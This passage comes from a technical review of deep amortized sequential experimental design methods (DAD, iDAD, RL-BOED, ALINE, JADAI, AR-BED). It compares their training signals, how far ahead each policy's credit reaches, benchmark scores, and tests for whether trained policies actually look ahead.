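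The survey measures how quickly people discount future rewards. In the model, £100 after D days is worth 100/(1 + kD) pounds today, where k differs from person to person. For the median person under the prior, a wait of about 70 days halves the value. The model also assumes that people choose inconsistently when the two options are close in value, and that they have at least a 1% chance of picking the worse one however far apart the options are. A question is most useful near the point where the person is indifferent. In an example from Foster and colleagues' slides on the method, the program repeatedly offers a choice between $49 today and $100 later. The participant takes the $49 when the delay is three months and again when it is four weeks, but prefers to wait when it is 16 days, so the program next offers a delay of 23 days.

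DAD gained at least 5.02 nats (about 7.2 bits) of information from 20 questions. Its rivals included methods designed for this task. A fixed questionnaire from 2009 gained 1.86 nats, and an adaptive rule from 2016 gained 3.5. The greedy loop in the table, a partly customised program called Badapted, came closest but took more than a second per question. This is probably DAD's most convincing result, because the bounds are tight and the competitors are strong.

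The epidemic problem is much smaller. Fifty healthy people become infected at an unknown rate, and the experimenter chooses how long to wait before counting the infected. She learns little about the rate if she counts so early that almost nobody is infected, or so late that almost everybody is. She does this four times, each with a new, independent outbreak. Foster and colleagues could calculate the information gained almost exactly for this problem, so they needed no bounds.

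They conclude that DAD beat both alternatives. Its advantage over the fixed plan is clear, at 0.09 nats with standard errors below 0.01, but its advantage over the greedy loop is 0.037 nats, about the same as the loop's standard error of 0.034. The loop was so slow that they could simulate only 500 campaigns with it, compared with 10,000 for DAD. They could run SeqBED, another greedy method, only once because a single campaign of four experiments took over seven hours. SeqBED gained 1.59 nats in that campaign and DAD gained 1.78 under the same infection rate, but one campaign is weak evidence.

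In all three problems, the test data were simulated from the same prior and likelihood that DAD had trained on. The results therefore show how well the network solves the stated problem, but not how well it would do with real survey participants whose answers don't follow the model.

### What the method requires

Foster and colleagues list three restrictions. One is that the likelihood must be explicit, meaning there is a formula for the probability of any outcome. The formula is needed because scoring a campaign means recalculating its probability under every rival. Many scientific simulators can produce outcomes but have no such formula. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) removed this restriction within the year.

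Designs must also be continuous, because the gradient depends on making small changes to a design, which is impossible when the design is a choice of one drug out of twelve. Lejeune Herman and colleagues got around this for designs in which every factor is either high or low. Their simulator uses the actual high and low settings, while the gradient calculation treats them as continuous.

The remaining restriction is that experiments must be independent of one another given the unknown. Both the order-invariant network and the simple product of likelihoods in the score depend on this independence. Time series usually violate it, as does any experiment that alters what it measures.

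The independence assumption also limits the kind of foresight that DAD can learn. If an outcome depends only on the unknown and the current design, an early experiment can help later ones only through what it reveals, not by improving an instrument or opening up a new source of data. Building a microscope, as in Hassoon and Dredze's examples, changes what later experiments can measure, so it falls outside the original method. DAD's networks could learn to place a first measurement for the sake of the second, but they could not learn to acquire capabilities, which is the main concern behind a horizon cap. That protection comes from the restricted model of the experiments and would disappear if someone extended the model to include instruments or access.

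### How training goes wrong

Some training failures are easy to see. *ALINE* (2025), which introduces a later method that learns to choose data and analyse it together, reports a case in which DAD's training failed to converge. Another is collapse, in which the network chooses the same or nearly the same design at every step, whatever the results. Lejeune Herman and colleagues found that maximising sPCE alone didn't prevent collapse in their high/low problems. The network's raw outputs grew so large that the random variation meant to keep it exploring no longer changed its choices, so they added a penalty on large outputs.

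They also write that repeating a design provides no additional information, which is too strong when outcomes are noisy. A second reading from the middle of the corridor still adds 0.21 bits on average, but moving to the middle of the favoured half adds 0.53, so a policy that never moves is still poor. An evaluator who sees repeated designs should check whether they depend on the results, as DAD's clusters of measurements around a source do.

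Saturation is harder to notice, because the training score levels off just as it would if the policy had become as good as possible. Comparing the score with log(L+1) and calculating the upper bound both help. The score is reliable if it is close to the upper bound, but if the gap is large, using more rivals may reveal differences between policies that were not visible in the training score.

These checks don't detect errors in the model. Foster's thesis points out that the EIG uses the model twice, once to simulate outcomes and once to evaluate what they reveal. A network trained on the wrong likelihood can have a high score, tight bounds and sensible-looking designs, and still choose badly in the real campaign.

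Foster tested DAD on campaigns of up to about 30 experiments, where it worked well, but expects two problems in longer ones. First, as results accumulate, the posterior moves further from the prior, so values drawn from the prior become less plausible rivals and the bound loosens. Second, it becomes harder to tell from a single score at the end how much the early designs contributed. Foster proposes better rivals for the first problem, and suggests that standard reinforcement learning algorithms may be more useful than DAD's direct approach when the horizon is long.

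## Training by reinforcement or from a simulator, and how far ahead the signal reaches

DAD needs a formula for the likelihood, designs that can vary smoothly, and experiments that don't affect one another. Later methods do without one or more of these by training the network on a different signal. The signal also determines how much credit an early design gets for later results, so changing it can change the training horizon. The stated objective is usually the total EIG or a bound on it, which rarely reveals the horizon, so one has to look at the rule that updates the network.

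### Simulators without a likelihood

*Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* opens with an example that motivates its method, iDAD. A chemical has leaked, and people need to find the source by measuring concentrations at a few well-chosen places. A simulator can produce plausible readings for any source, but there may be no formula for the probability of a reading, and without one DAD can't score a campaign.

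iDAD trains a second network, called a critic, alongside the policy. The critic takes a complete history and a candidate for the unknown, and returns a number, U(h_T, θ), which is higher the better the two match. The objective is sPCE with exp U in place of the likelihood:

E[ log exp U(h_T, θ₀) − log ( (1/(L+1)) Σ exp U(h_T, θ_ℓ) ) ]

Training adjusts both networks to raise this quantity. It never exceeds the total EIG, so a poor critic makes a policy look worse than it is. With the best possible critic, the quantity equals sPCE.

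In the corridor, two readings of "left" had a probability of 0.81, 0.09 or 0.01, depending on the room. A critic could replace these probabilities with scores of 4.4, 2.2 and 0, because the exponentials of the scores are in the same ratio, 81 to 9 to 1. It can learn the scores from simulated histories, each paired with the room that produced it and with rooms that didn't. Like sPCE, the objective cannot exceed log(L+1). iDAD can instead use a bound called NWJ, which can match the total EIG exactly but is harder to estimate reliably.

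iDAD's gradient, like DAD's, runs back through the entire simulated campaign, so the first of T designs gets credit for the T − 1 results that follow. Doing without the likelihood reduces the information gained only slightly. *JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores on the problem with two hidden sources. With 10 measurements, iDAD gained at least 7.75 nats and DAD at least 7.97. With 20, the figures were 10.08 and 10.42.

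iDAD also drops the requirement that experiments be independent given the unknown. Its simulator takes the history as an input, so an early design can change the system that later experiments measure. A policy trained this way could learn to prepare the ground physically for later experiments, which DAD's policies could not. But the simulator has to be differentiable and the designs continuous, so a yes/no step such as acquiring an instrument doesn't fit directly.

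### Rewards after every experiment

*Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a differentiable likelihood by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards, and learns which actions lead to more reward. The method, usually called RL-BOED, treats designs as actions and information as the reward. It still needs a likelihood to calculate the rewards, and it works with discrete designs.

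The objective is again sPCE. Rewarding the policy after each experiment with its sPCE score so far would be a mistake, because the information from the first experiment would count again at every later step. Blau and colleagues reward only the change:

r_t = log p(y_t | θ₀, ξ_t) − log Σ p(h_t | θ_ℓ) + log Σ p(h_{t−1} | θ_ℓ)

Here h_t is the history after t experiments. In the corridor, with all eight rooms as candidates, the first "left" earns 0.85 bits and the second earns 0.97. They add up to 1.82, the complete campaign's score under DAD. Blau and colleagues prove that the expected sum of rewards equals sPCE if rewards are not discounted.

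RL-BOED also trains a critic, which, unlike iDAD's, estimates how much reward is still to come in a campaign after a given design. The policy shifts towards designs with high estimates.

On the two-source problem with 30 measurements, RL-BOED gained between 11.73 and 12.36 nats and DAD between 10.97 and 12.38. Blau and colleagues conclude that RL-BOED is better, which is likely but not certain, since the ranges overlap. They also trained a version of RL-BOED that received the same total reward, but only at the end instead of after every experiment. It gained clearly less, between 9.79 and 9.90 nats. The two versions had the same network design and equivalent objectives, so the difference of nearly 2 nats came from the timing of the rewards.

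Blau and colleagues attribute part of RL-BOED's success to exploration. DAD's network always picks the same design for a given history, and training improves it in small steps, so it can get stuck with a mediocre strategy. RL-BOED's policy samples designs from a learned distribution, so it keeps trying alternatives during training.

Learning to acquire an instrument would generally require both yes/no designs and experiments that affect later ones. RL-BOED allows yes/no designs but assumes independent experiments, while iDAD allows experiments to affect later ones but does not allow yes/no designs. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit for problems that need both. Designs can be discrete, outcomes can depend on the history, and users can combine a problem with any compatible training method.

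### Training the choice and the analysis together

DAD and RL-BOED choose experiments but don't analyze the results. *ALINE* does both with one transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Given the past experiments and their results, it returns an approximate posterior and picks the next design from a list of candidates. The user can also choose which parameters or predictions to learn about, without retraining the network.

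ALINE's objective is a lower bound on the total EIG, in which the network's own posterior, q, replaces the true one. The reward for an experiment is the rise in the log-probability that q assigns to the truth:

R_t = log q(θ₀ | h_t) − log q(θ₀ | h_{t−1})

After the first "left" in the corridor, an accurate q would raise the true room's probability from 0.125 to 0.225. The reward is 0.85 bits, the same as in RL-BOED, but calculating it requires no likelihood or rivals. An inaccurate q gives misleading rewards, so training begins with a period of random designs that trains only q.

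On a version of the search problem with one source and 30 measurements, ALINE gained at least 8.91 nats, compared with 7.70 for RL-BOED and 7.33 for DAD. ALINE took 21 hours to train and RL-BOED took 63. ALINE's posterior is less dependable when there are two sources. Bracher and colleagues trained it on that problem and found that its posteriors were an average distance of 3.64 from those of a slow but accurate reference method, compared with 0.07 for their own method. ALINE approximates each coordinate separately, so it can't represent the fact that swapping the two sources leaves the signal unchanged.

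JADAI uses one network to summarise the history, one to pick the next design, and one to draw samples from the posterior. The last is a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, and it can represent a posterior with several separate peaks. JADAI trains without rewards by measuring the posterior network's error after every simulated experiment, then differentiating the errors with respect to the weights of all three networks.

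With two sources and 30 measurements, JADAI gained at least 12.82 nats. With 10 measurements, it gained 6.74 at best, well below DAD's 7.97. In another test, the policy chose six small patches of a handwritten digit, and the posterior network reconstructed the whole image from them. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, JADAI scored up to 0.99 and an earlier method, CoDiff, scored 0.83. When both used random patches, they scored about the same, so JADAI's advantage came mostly from choosing better patches.

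| Method | Likelihood formula | Simulator derivatives | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | Needed | Needed | Continuous |
| iDAD | Not needed | Needed | Continuous |
| RL-BOED | Needed | Not needed | Continuous or discrete |
| ALINE | Not needed | Not needed | From a list of candidates |
| JADAI | Not needed | Needed | Continuous |

### One benchmark, measured twice

Several of these methods have been tested on the same economics task, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The program shows a simulated person two baskets, each with some amount of three goods, and the person rates how much they prefer one to the other. The aim is to learn five numbers that describe the person's preferences from ten such questions. Good questions are hard to find because the person is indifferent between nearly identical baskets, while the rating for very different baskets is noisy and tends to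 land at the end of the scale.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, from November 2026, compares the methods on this task as a baseline for its own method, which also uses outside information. The table shows its scores without outside information alongside those from the original ALINE paper. All scores are lower bounds on total EIG in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

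| Method | November 2026 comparison | ALINE paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Random designs | 9.05 ± 0.26 | 9.05 ± 0.26 |
| DAD | 11.52 ± 0.17 | 10.77 ± 0.15 |
| ALINE | 13.37 ± 0.15 | 14.37 ± 0.08 |
| RL-BOED | 14.34 ± 0.13 | 14.60 ± 0.10 |

The methods rank in the same order both times, but ALINE trailed RL-BOED by 0.23 nats in 2025 and by 0.97 in 2026, even though the two papers share several authors. A difference of less than a nat between methods on this task therefore means little unless the same people ran both under the same conditions. JADAI's published score of 14.85 is the highest, but it comes from a different set of runs.

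Kerrigan and colleagues reimplemented many of these methods in one framework and found that none was best on every task. Details of the network mattered a great deal. For example, DAD improved substantially when they gave its network the current position in the campaign as an input, which the original doesn't do. On several popular tasks, a well-tuned list of designs fixed in advance performed surprisingly close to the adaptive methods.

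We therefore can't tell from these scores how far ahead each method's training signal reached. RL-BOED may beat ALINE on CES because it gives early designs more credit for later results, or because it can choose any pair of baskets. ALINE's training commands for the task give it a list of only 100 candidate pairs, which could easily miss the best ones.

### Finding the training horizon in the update rule

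Many reinforcement learning algorithms update a policy in the same basic way. They work out which change to the weights would make the chosen design more probable, and multiply it by a number that represents how well things went. That number is the design's credit:

credit for design t = w₀ r_t + w₁ r_{t+1} + w₂ r_{t+2} + …

The training horizon is the largest k for which w_k isn't zero. In REINFORCE, the textbook version, the credit is the return. Blau and colleagues used the reinforcement learning library garage, whose documentation defines the return as the sum of discounted rewards from the current step to the end.

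Suppose the searcher in the corridor cares only about the room and can take three readings. She has two receivers, her crude one and the error-free one that may be wired backwards. With the crude receiver, she gains about 0.53 bits per reading, or 1.58 in total. She can instead use her first reading to test the other receiver's wiring. This gives her no information about the room, but she then gains a full bit from each of the next two readings, or 2 in total. The table shows how much credit each first move gets, assuming she makes good use of it afterwards.

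| Credit for the first design (bits) | Crude receiver | Wiring test |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.53 | 0 |
| Rewards from two experiments | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Rewards from all three | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| All three, discount 0.9 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| All three, discount 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Its own reward plus an accurate critic's estimate | 1.58 | 2.00 |

The second row is an example of a return window, which counts rewards for a set number of experiments and ignores the rest. The wiring test wins only if the window includes all three experiments. Simulating campaigns of only two experiments would have the same effect as a two-experiment window, because a rollout produces no rewards after it ends. The length of the real campaign doesn't change the training horizon. For example, the released commands for ALINE's search problem train on 30 measurements and evaluate on 35, but the extra five don't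 extend the horizon.

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards but doesn't remove them. At a discount factor of 0.5, the second reward counts half as much as the first, and the third a quarter as much. The horizon is still strictly two later experiments, but the policy learns the same first move as a greedy one. It learns to start with the wiring test only if the discount factor is above about 0.67. In a campaign of 30 experiments, the last reward's weight in the credit for the first design is 0.75 at a discount factor of 0.99, 0.05 at 0.9, and about two billionths at 0.5. Someone checking a horizon therefore needs the discount factor as well as the number of steps.

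The last row is the easiest to misread. Many algorithms avoid the noise in long sums of rewards by using a target that covers one step:

r_t + γ V(h_t)

V is a critic's estimate of the reward still to come, much like Huan and Marzouk's value function. The rule is not greedy, even though it contains only one actual reward, because V estimates the rest. The critic is trained on targets of the same form, so over many updates its estimate at the first experiment comes to include the value of late ones.

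RL-BOED learns in this way, so a limit on the number of rewards in its target would not limit how far ahead it plans. That depends on the discount in the critic's target and the length of the campaigns the critic learned from. Blau and colleagues' proof that the method maximises sPCE assumes a discount factor of 1, and a run with a lower factor would give less weight to later rewards. The critic can also use a discount when the stated objective has none, as in Shen and colleagues' method.

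DAD, iDAD and JADAI differentiate the score directly, so they have no separate credit term to inspect. The place to check instead is wherever the code stops a gradient, with an operation usually called "detach". This operation passes a number on unchanged, but the software treats that number as a constant when differentiating. A detached design still affects the simulated campaign but gets no credit for its later effects through that connection.

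### ALINE's printed loss

ALINE's stated objective covers the whole campaign. The loss that trains its policy is

−Σ γ^t R_t log π(ξ_t | h_{t−1})

where π is the probability of choosing the design. The November 2026 paper prints the same loss, apart from a constant factor, and describes its training scheme as ALINE's, unchanged. Both papers define R_t as the gain from experiment t alone.

Read literally, this loss gives a design no credit for later gains. In a campaign of three experiments, it multiplies the first design's log-probability by R₁, whereas REINFORCE would use R₁ + R₂ + R₃. The searcher's wiring test would get a credit of zero and her crude receiver 0.53, so training would make the wiring test less likely. The training horizon would be zero and the policy close to greedy. The factor γ^t wouldn't help, because it only makes updates to later designs smaller, and it has no effect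 when γ is 1, the value in the 2026 paper.

The 2026 paper argues that training favours designs that improve the final result, because the rewards add up to the final log-probability minus a constant. The sum is correct, but the printed loss doesn't multiply each design's log-probability by that sum, or even by the rewards still to come, as it would need to for the sum to affect that design.

The problem may be in the notation rather than the method. *ALINE* describes the loss as maximising cumulative discounted reward and cites the standard policy gradient theorem, which uses the long-run value of an action. The factor γ^t also appears in textbook versions of REINFORCE, where it multiplies the full return. If R_t in the loss meant the return from step t onwards, only the paper's definition of R_t would be inconsistent with the rest.

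The printed algorithm suggests the opposite. It updates the network inside the loop over experiments, right after calculating each reward and before the later rewards exist. But the paper describes the loss as covering a whole episode, so the algorithm may be a simplification too.

The training commands in Huang's *Amortized Active Learning and Inference Engine (ALINE)*, the method's code repository, set γ to 1 for learning unknown functions and to 0.99 for a model of human perception. Either version of the loss would have this setting, so the commands don't show which one the code uses. To find out, someone would have to check whether the code adds up later rewards before multiplying. Until then, it would be wrong to call ALINE greedy based on the equation or far-sighted based on the stated objective.

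Its good scores also don't show whether the literal reading is right. If it is, a well-trained, nearly greedy policy can beat DAD on both the search problem and CES, which is plausible given how much other details of training matter.

### What JADAI's detached history leaves out

JADAI's case is clearer, because its paper explains where the gradients stop and tests some of the alternatives. Let ℓ_t be the posterior network's error after experiment t, and let an asterisk mark a detached value. The quantity that training maximises is

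u = Σ (ℓ*_{t−1} − ℓ_t)

The value of this sum is minus the final error, since the intermediate terms cancel. They don't cancel in the gradient, because the detached terms count as constants, so training lowers the sum of the errors after every experiment. Bracher and colleagues do this on purpose, so that the posterior network learns from every stage of a campaign.

It also trains the policy to favor early gains, because an early gain lowers every error that follows. In a campaign of 30 experiments, the first experiment's gain counts 30 times and the last one's counts once. Blau and colleagues designed their reward to avoid this repeated counting. In the example of cutting a line at two points, the first gain would count twice as much as the second, which is equivalent to a discount of 0.5. The best first cut would then be at about 0.41, between the greedy 1/2 and the far-sighted 1/3.

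JADAI usually also draws the length of each simulated campaign at random, from 1 up to the maximum, so late experiments are often missing. With a maximum of 30, the first gain gets 465 times the weight of the last. The first design's training horizon is still 29 in the longest campaigns, but the final result has little influence on that design.

JADAI also detaches the summary of the history that it feeds the policy when picking a design, so gradients can't pass from a later design back to the results that prompted it. In the search for two sources, an early measurement can improve the final posterior both by adding a reading that may complement later ones and by steering later measurements to better places.

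JADAI credits each design for the measurement it produces, including how well that measurement complements later ones, but not for its influence on later designs. When training computes the effect of shifting the first measurement, it holds the later ones fixed. This removes the term in DAD's chain rule in which the first experiment changes the second. In a campaign of 30 experiments, only the direct route from the first experiment to the final score remains, out of 537 million. The policy can still learn to respond to its results, because each later design gets credit for its own effect on the errors. But training does not reward an early measurement for helping the policy choose later designs.

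Preparation can therefore still earn credit. If the searcher's later readings already use the second receiver, a wiring test makes them intelligible, and the final error falls even with those readings held fixed. If her later readings use the crude receiver, the test is worthless unless they change as well, and JADAI's gradient doesn't take that change into account. (JADAI itself needs continuous designs, so this is only an analogy.)

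An optional window, W, shortens the horizon further by detaching older designs and outcomes. According to the text, the error after experiment t affects only the W most recent designs, so with W = 5 a design gets credit for its own result and the next four. The printed algorithm detaches old entries after calculating the error, so a design also gets credit for a fifth later result. Either way, gains within the window are weighted unequally. In the text's version, a design's own gain counts five times, the next gain four times, and so on down to one.

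Bracher and colleagues tested these choices on the two-source problem. The table shows lower bounds on total EIG in nats, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors.

| Training variant | After 10 measurements | After 30 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard JADAI | 6.79 ± 0.01 | 12.71 ± 0.09 |
| Window of five | 6.53 ± 0.03 | 12.54 ± 0.06 |
| Every campaign has 30 measurements | 6.43 ± 0.13 | 13.19 ± 0.05 |
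| Policy's input not detached | 5.22 ± 0.25 | 7.94 ± 0.43 |

Restoring the steering credit made training unstable, and the result was worse than the 8.30 nats that random measurements gain. The problem probably comes from combining these routes with JADAI's more complicated history network, rather than from steering credit itself, since DAD trains with all of them intact and reaches 10.97 nats.

Always simulating 30 measurements improved the final score but lowered the score after 10 measurements, which fits the change in weights. A laboratory that knows how many experiments it will run should train its policy for that number, as Bracher and colleagues recommend.

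The window of five is the closest thing here to a direct test of a shorter training horizon. Detaching old designs removes credit only from the policy, and the other two networks still learn from the full history. Bracher and colleagues call the result noticeably worse, but cutting the horizon from 29 to four or five lowered the score by only 0.17 nats after 30 measurements, less than two standard errors. The true loss may be larger, because scores computed with a million rivals cannot exceed 13.8 nats and differences shrink near that ceiling. Location finding is also an easy case. Bracher and colleagues describe its best policy as relatively simple, and the problem doesn't require long preparation before the first useful measurement.

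## Testing whether a trained policy looks ahead

The update rule determines how far ahead training can teach a policy to look, but the policy may not learn to look that far. A network with a training horizon of 29 may still choose the most informative experiment at each step, either because planning ahead doesn't help on that problem or because training didn't produce a better strategy. To tell whether a policy looks ahead, one has to examine its choices.

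### Why beating a greedy method proves little

The usual evidence for look-ahead is that a trained policy gathers more total information than a greedy method, but this comparison can't separate foresight from avoiding errors in approximating the posterior. A greedy loop that misses one of the posterior's peaks, for example, picks a good measurement for the wrong beliefs. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy loop's poor approximation may partly explain DAD's win on the two-source problem. Rainforth and colleagues note that researchers have attributed the advantage of trained policies to a combination of foresight and avoiding such errors.

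A trained policy can outperform a greedy method without looking ahead. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to play Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden target by asking yes/no questions. In the basic version of its method, AR-BED, training rewards each question only for its own EIG, so the policy is greedy by design. The trained model did better in most categories than BED-LLM, an earlier greedy method that estimates the EIG of candidate questions during the game, using the language model's own guesses about the possible targets and answers. It also took 39 seconds per game, compared with 40 minutes for BED-LLM.

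Neither method looks ahead, so the difference must have another cause. Kriz and colleagues attribute it to training the model's reasoning and to the better information used to compute its rewards. That information came from a larger model, GPT-5, which judged how likely each answer would be for each of 200 animals.

The same one-step training also helped with medical questions. After practising on synthetic diagnosis games, the model asked each simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 made a diagnosis from the answers. Training raised accuracy from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 dermatology cases (four more correct diagnoses), and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from specialties outside the training (five more). The model may well have learned to ask better questions, but its training did not reward it for planning them.

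### Comparing the policy with an exact greedy design

One remedy is to use a problem small enough to calculate the greedy choice without approximating the posterior. Foster and colleagues did this with one source on a line and two readings. The source's position has a standard normal prior. They calculated the EIG at 300 possible reading points between −3 and 3 by numerical integration over a grid of 600 source positions.

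The exact greedy policy takes its first reading at 0, in the middle of the prior. The two sides are then equally likely, and the policy takes its second reading on the left or the right with equal probability. DAD's network takes its first reading at about −0.4 and its second to the right of that, and its total EIG is higher than the greedy policy's.

Starting off-centre helps the policy infer which side the source is on. Suppose the first reading suggests that the source is 1 unit away. If the reading was taken at 0, the source could be at −1 or 1, which are equally likely under the prior. If it was taken at −0.4, the source could be at −1.4 or 0.6, and 0.6 is about 2.2 times as likely under the prior. The policy can therefore take its second reading on the right.

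This result is better evidence of look-ahead than DAD's much larger win with 30 readings. An exact greedy policy takes the largest available gain at every step, so another policy can beat its total only by accepting a smaller gain at some step and more than making up for it later. The exception is a tie, because two greedy policies that break it differently can end with different totals. The first readings are also about 20 steps of the design grid apart, which is too far to be a rounding effect.

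The table compares a policy's immediate EIG with that of the exact greedy choice at the same history, and its total EIG over the campaign with that of the exact greedy policy. Both comparisons are needed because a badly trained network would also miss the greedy design, but it wouldn't gain more information overall.

| Immediate EIG | Total EIG | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | The policy looks ahead |
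| Equal | Equal | The policy is greedy, or look-ahead gains nothing here |
| Lower | Equal or lower | Poor training, or foresight that doesn't pay |
| Higher | Any | An error, since nothing can exceed the exact maximum |

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Foster and colleagues found the exact calculation extremely demanding even in one dimension, and it gets harder as results accumulate and the posterior becomes more sharply peaked. Their test covers one problem and one later experiment, so it shows that DAD can learn to look one step ahead, but not how far ahead the 30-reading network looks.

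In small problems with a limited set of possible results, one can also calculate the best policy. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) does this for problems without hidden states that are seen only through noisy measurements. The difference between the greedy policy's total and the best policy's total is the most that look-ahead could add. In the example of cutting a line at two points, that difference is only 0.085 bits, so an experiment with an error of 0.1 bits would be too imprecise to test for look-ahead.

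### Changing only the training horizon

Another approach is to train two policies in the same way, except that only one gets credit for later results. Any difference between them then comes from the longer horizon or from chance, not from a poor posterior approximation in another method. JADAI's five-experiment window was a test of this kind, though its shorter horizon was still four or five experiments.

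AR-BED makes the comparison easy because the horizon is an explicit setting, K. A design gets credit for the EIG of K experiments, its own and the K − 1 that follow, discounted by a factor γ per step. K = 1 is therefore greedy, and K = 2 gives a training horizon of one. During training, the language model proposes several designs for each history. The current policy then chooses K − 1 further simulated experiments after each design, and training makes the designs with above-average credit more likely. The finished policy runs no simulations, so its search depth is zero for any K, and a cap on search depth would not distinguish K = 1 from K = 2.

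Kriz and colleagues tested this on Cube-NM, a small artificial diagnosis task that they adapted from an existing benchmark. A patient has one of 32 diseases and, independently, one of three contexts. There are 24 disease tests in three blocks of eight, and the context determines which block is informative. A separate context test reveals which block is informative but nothing about the disease. The policy receives only shuffled test names and must learn from experience what each test does.

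The one-step value of the context test is zero, because the context and the disease are independent. Its two-step value is

Q₂(context) = γ × E[ EIG of the best disease test once the context is known ]

which is positive if every context has at least one informative test. A one-step reward therefore gives the context test no credit, and a two-step reward gives it some.

Kriz and colleagues' derivation stops there, but the context test needs more than a positive value. It also has to beat starting with a disease test, and whether it does depends on the details of the task. The table compares two invented versions. In the "clear" version, a test from the active block is positive for half of the diseases and negative for the rest, and tests from other blocks are always inconclusive. In the "ambiguous" version, a test from the active block is positive for a quarter of the diseases, negative for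 a quarter and inconclusive for half. The values are in bits, with γ = 0.9, and assume that each new test splits the remaining diseases in the same proportions.

| Version and horizon | Context test first | Disease test first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, one step | 0 | 0.33 |
| Clear, two steps | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ambiguous, one step | 0 | 0.36 |
| Ambiguous, two steps | 1.35 | 0.92 |

In the clear version, an inconclusive result rules out a block by itself, so the policy learns about the context while it tests for the disease. Without discounting, both openings would be worth 1 bit, and the discount makes the disease test the better one. In the ambiguous version, an inconclusive result might come from the right block or the wrong one, so it is worth using a whole test to ask about the context. Anyone designing a task like this should calculate both columns before training a policy.

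Kriz and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, once with K = 1 and once with K = 2, for 250 updates each. They ran both policies on all 96 combinations of disease and context. After each test, they used an exact Bayesian calculation to identify the most probable disease, so the scores depend only on which tests the policy chose, not on how well the language model diagnoses.

| Tests taken | Correct with K = 1 | Correct with K = 2 |
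|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The K = 2 policy learned to choose the context test almost every time, while the K = 1 policy preferred a test that was immediately informative. After one test, the K = 2 policy is right in 1 case out of 32, which is chance level, because the test has given it no information about the disease. After five tests, it is right in 72 of the 96 cases, against 29 for the K = 1 policy. The early loss is as informative as the later gain, because a K = 2 policy that was simply better trained would be expected to lead from the start.

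These results come from a single training seed, with one training run for each value of K. The scores for these two policies cover every combination, so they contain no sampling error, but they don't show how much the results would vary with another pair of training runs. A policy can only learn the value of the context test after trying it, so luck during training could matter a lot. Kriz and colleagues say the results support the mechanism, but they don't claim that the policy is optimal.

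Part of the 43-case gap may also come from poor learning rather than from the K = 1 policy's short horizon. That policy solved only eight more cases between its third and fifth tests. An exact greedy policy would use every conclusive result to work out which block was active, and then choose from that block. The trained policy may have failed to do this. With 25 tests and 96 combinations, a computer could easily calculate the exact greedy policy and settle the question.

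### A much smaller effect in Twenty Questions

Cube-NM was built to reward look-ahead, unlike most tasks. Kriz and colleagues also trained a larger model, Gemma-4-E4B, on Twenty Questions with K = 1, 2 and 3. They started all three policies from the same 180 unfinished animal games and measured the EIG per question over the next one, two or three questions. This evaluation horizon is separate from K. The table shows differences from the K = 1 policy in nats per question.

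| Evaluation horizon | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | −0.0020 | +0.0057 |
| 2 questions | +0.0062 | +0.0070 |
| 3 questions | +0.0116 | +0.0080 |

The K = 2 column has the pattern expected from look-ahead, with a slight loss at first and a gain later. But the largest difference is only about 3.5% of the roughly 0.33 nats per question that the K = 1 policy gains in full animal games.

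The K = 3 column casts further doubt on it. The K = 3 policy beats the K = 1 policy on the next question, which is what K = 1 training optimises. A longer horizon shouldn't help there, so the K = 1 policy probably fell a little short of the best greedy policy. That shortfall of 0.0057 nats is almost as large as the K = 2 policy's gain over two questions. The uncertainty estimates come from repeated evaluations of the same trained models, not from new training runs, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

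Two features of the training also weakened the signal. The discount factor was 0.5, compared with 0.9 in Cube-NM, so a question that sacrificed some information was worth asking only if it increased the information gained from the next question by more than twice that amount. The simulated games continued with the most likely answer instead of a randomly drawn one, so training never covered what a question would lead to after a less likely answer.

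Looking ahead may help little in Twenty Questions. If a player could ask any yes/no question and always got a reliable answer, halving the remaining candidates each time would be an excellent strategy, and a greedy player does that. But real questions don't always split the candidates evenly. To measure how much this matters, Kriz and colleagues had GPT-5 propose four questions at each of many points in the game, and simulated eight continuations of each question. In the first few turns, the question with the highest immediate EIG was also the best over a longer stretch only 20–40% of the time. By turns eight to ten, this rose to 60–70%.

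The early figure is weaker evidence that look-ahead matters than it looks, because picking one of four questions at random would agree 25% of the time. With only eight continuations per question, noise could account for much of the disagreement. Choosing the first question by its estimated three-question value left 18.0 candidates after three questions, compared with 20.3 when choosing by immediate EIG. Noise may exaggerate this difference too, because the winning question was chosen and scored using the same estimates.

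A third measurement is harder to connect with foresight. Kriz and colleagues stopped games partway through and asked each model about the hidden object's attributes. After five turns, the K = 3 policy answered 32.7% correctly and the K = 1 policy 29.7%. After 20 turns, the scores were 43.4% and 43.8%, respectively. A far-sighted policy should start behind and finish ahead, but the K = 3 policy started ahead and finished slightly behind. However, the later averages include only unfinished games. Each model also answered from evidence it had gathered itself, so the scores reflect both how well it chose questions and how well it used the answers.

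### When greedy choices are nearly as good

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a greedy policy can't do very badly. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define the best-known one. Let Δ(e | h) be the expected benefit of experiment e after history h. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | h) ≥ Δ(e | h′)

for every experiment e not yet run and every history h′ that extends h. In words, an experiment never becomes more useful as other results come in. If, in addition, no experiment has a negative expected benefit, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best policy achieves with the same number of experiments. If the greedy policy may run twice as many, the figure rises to 86%.

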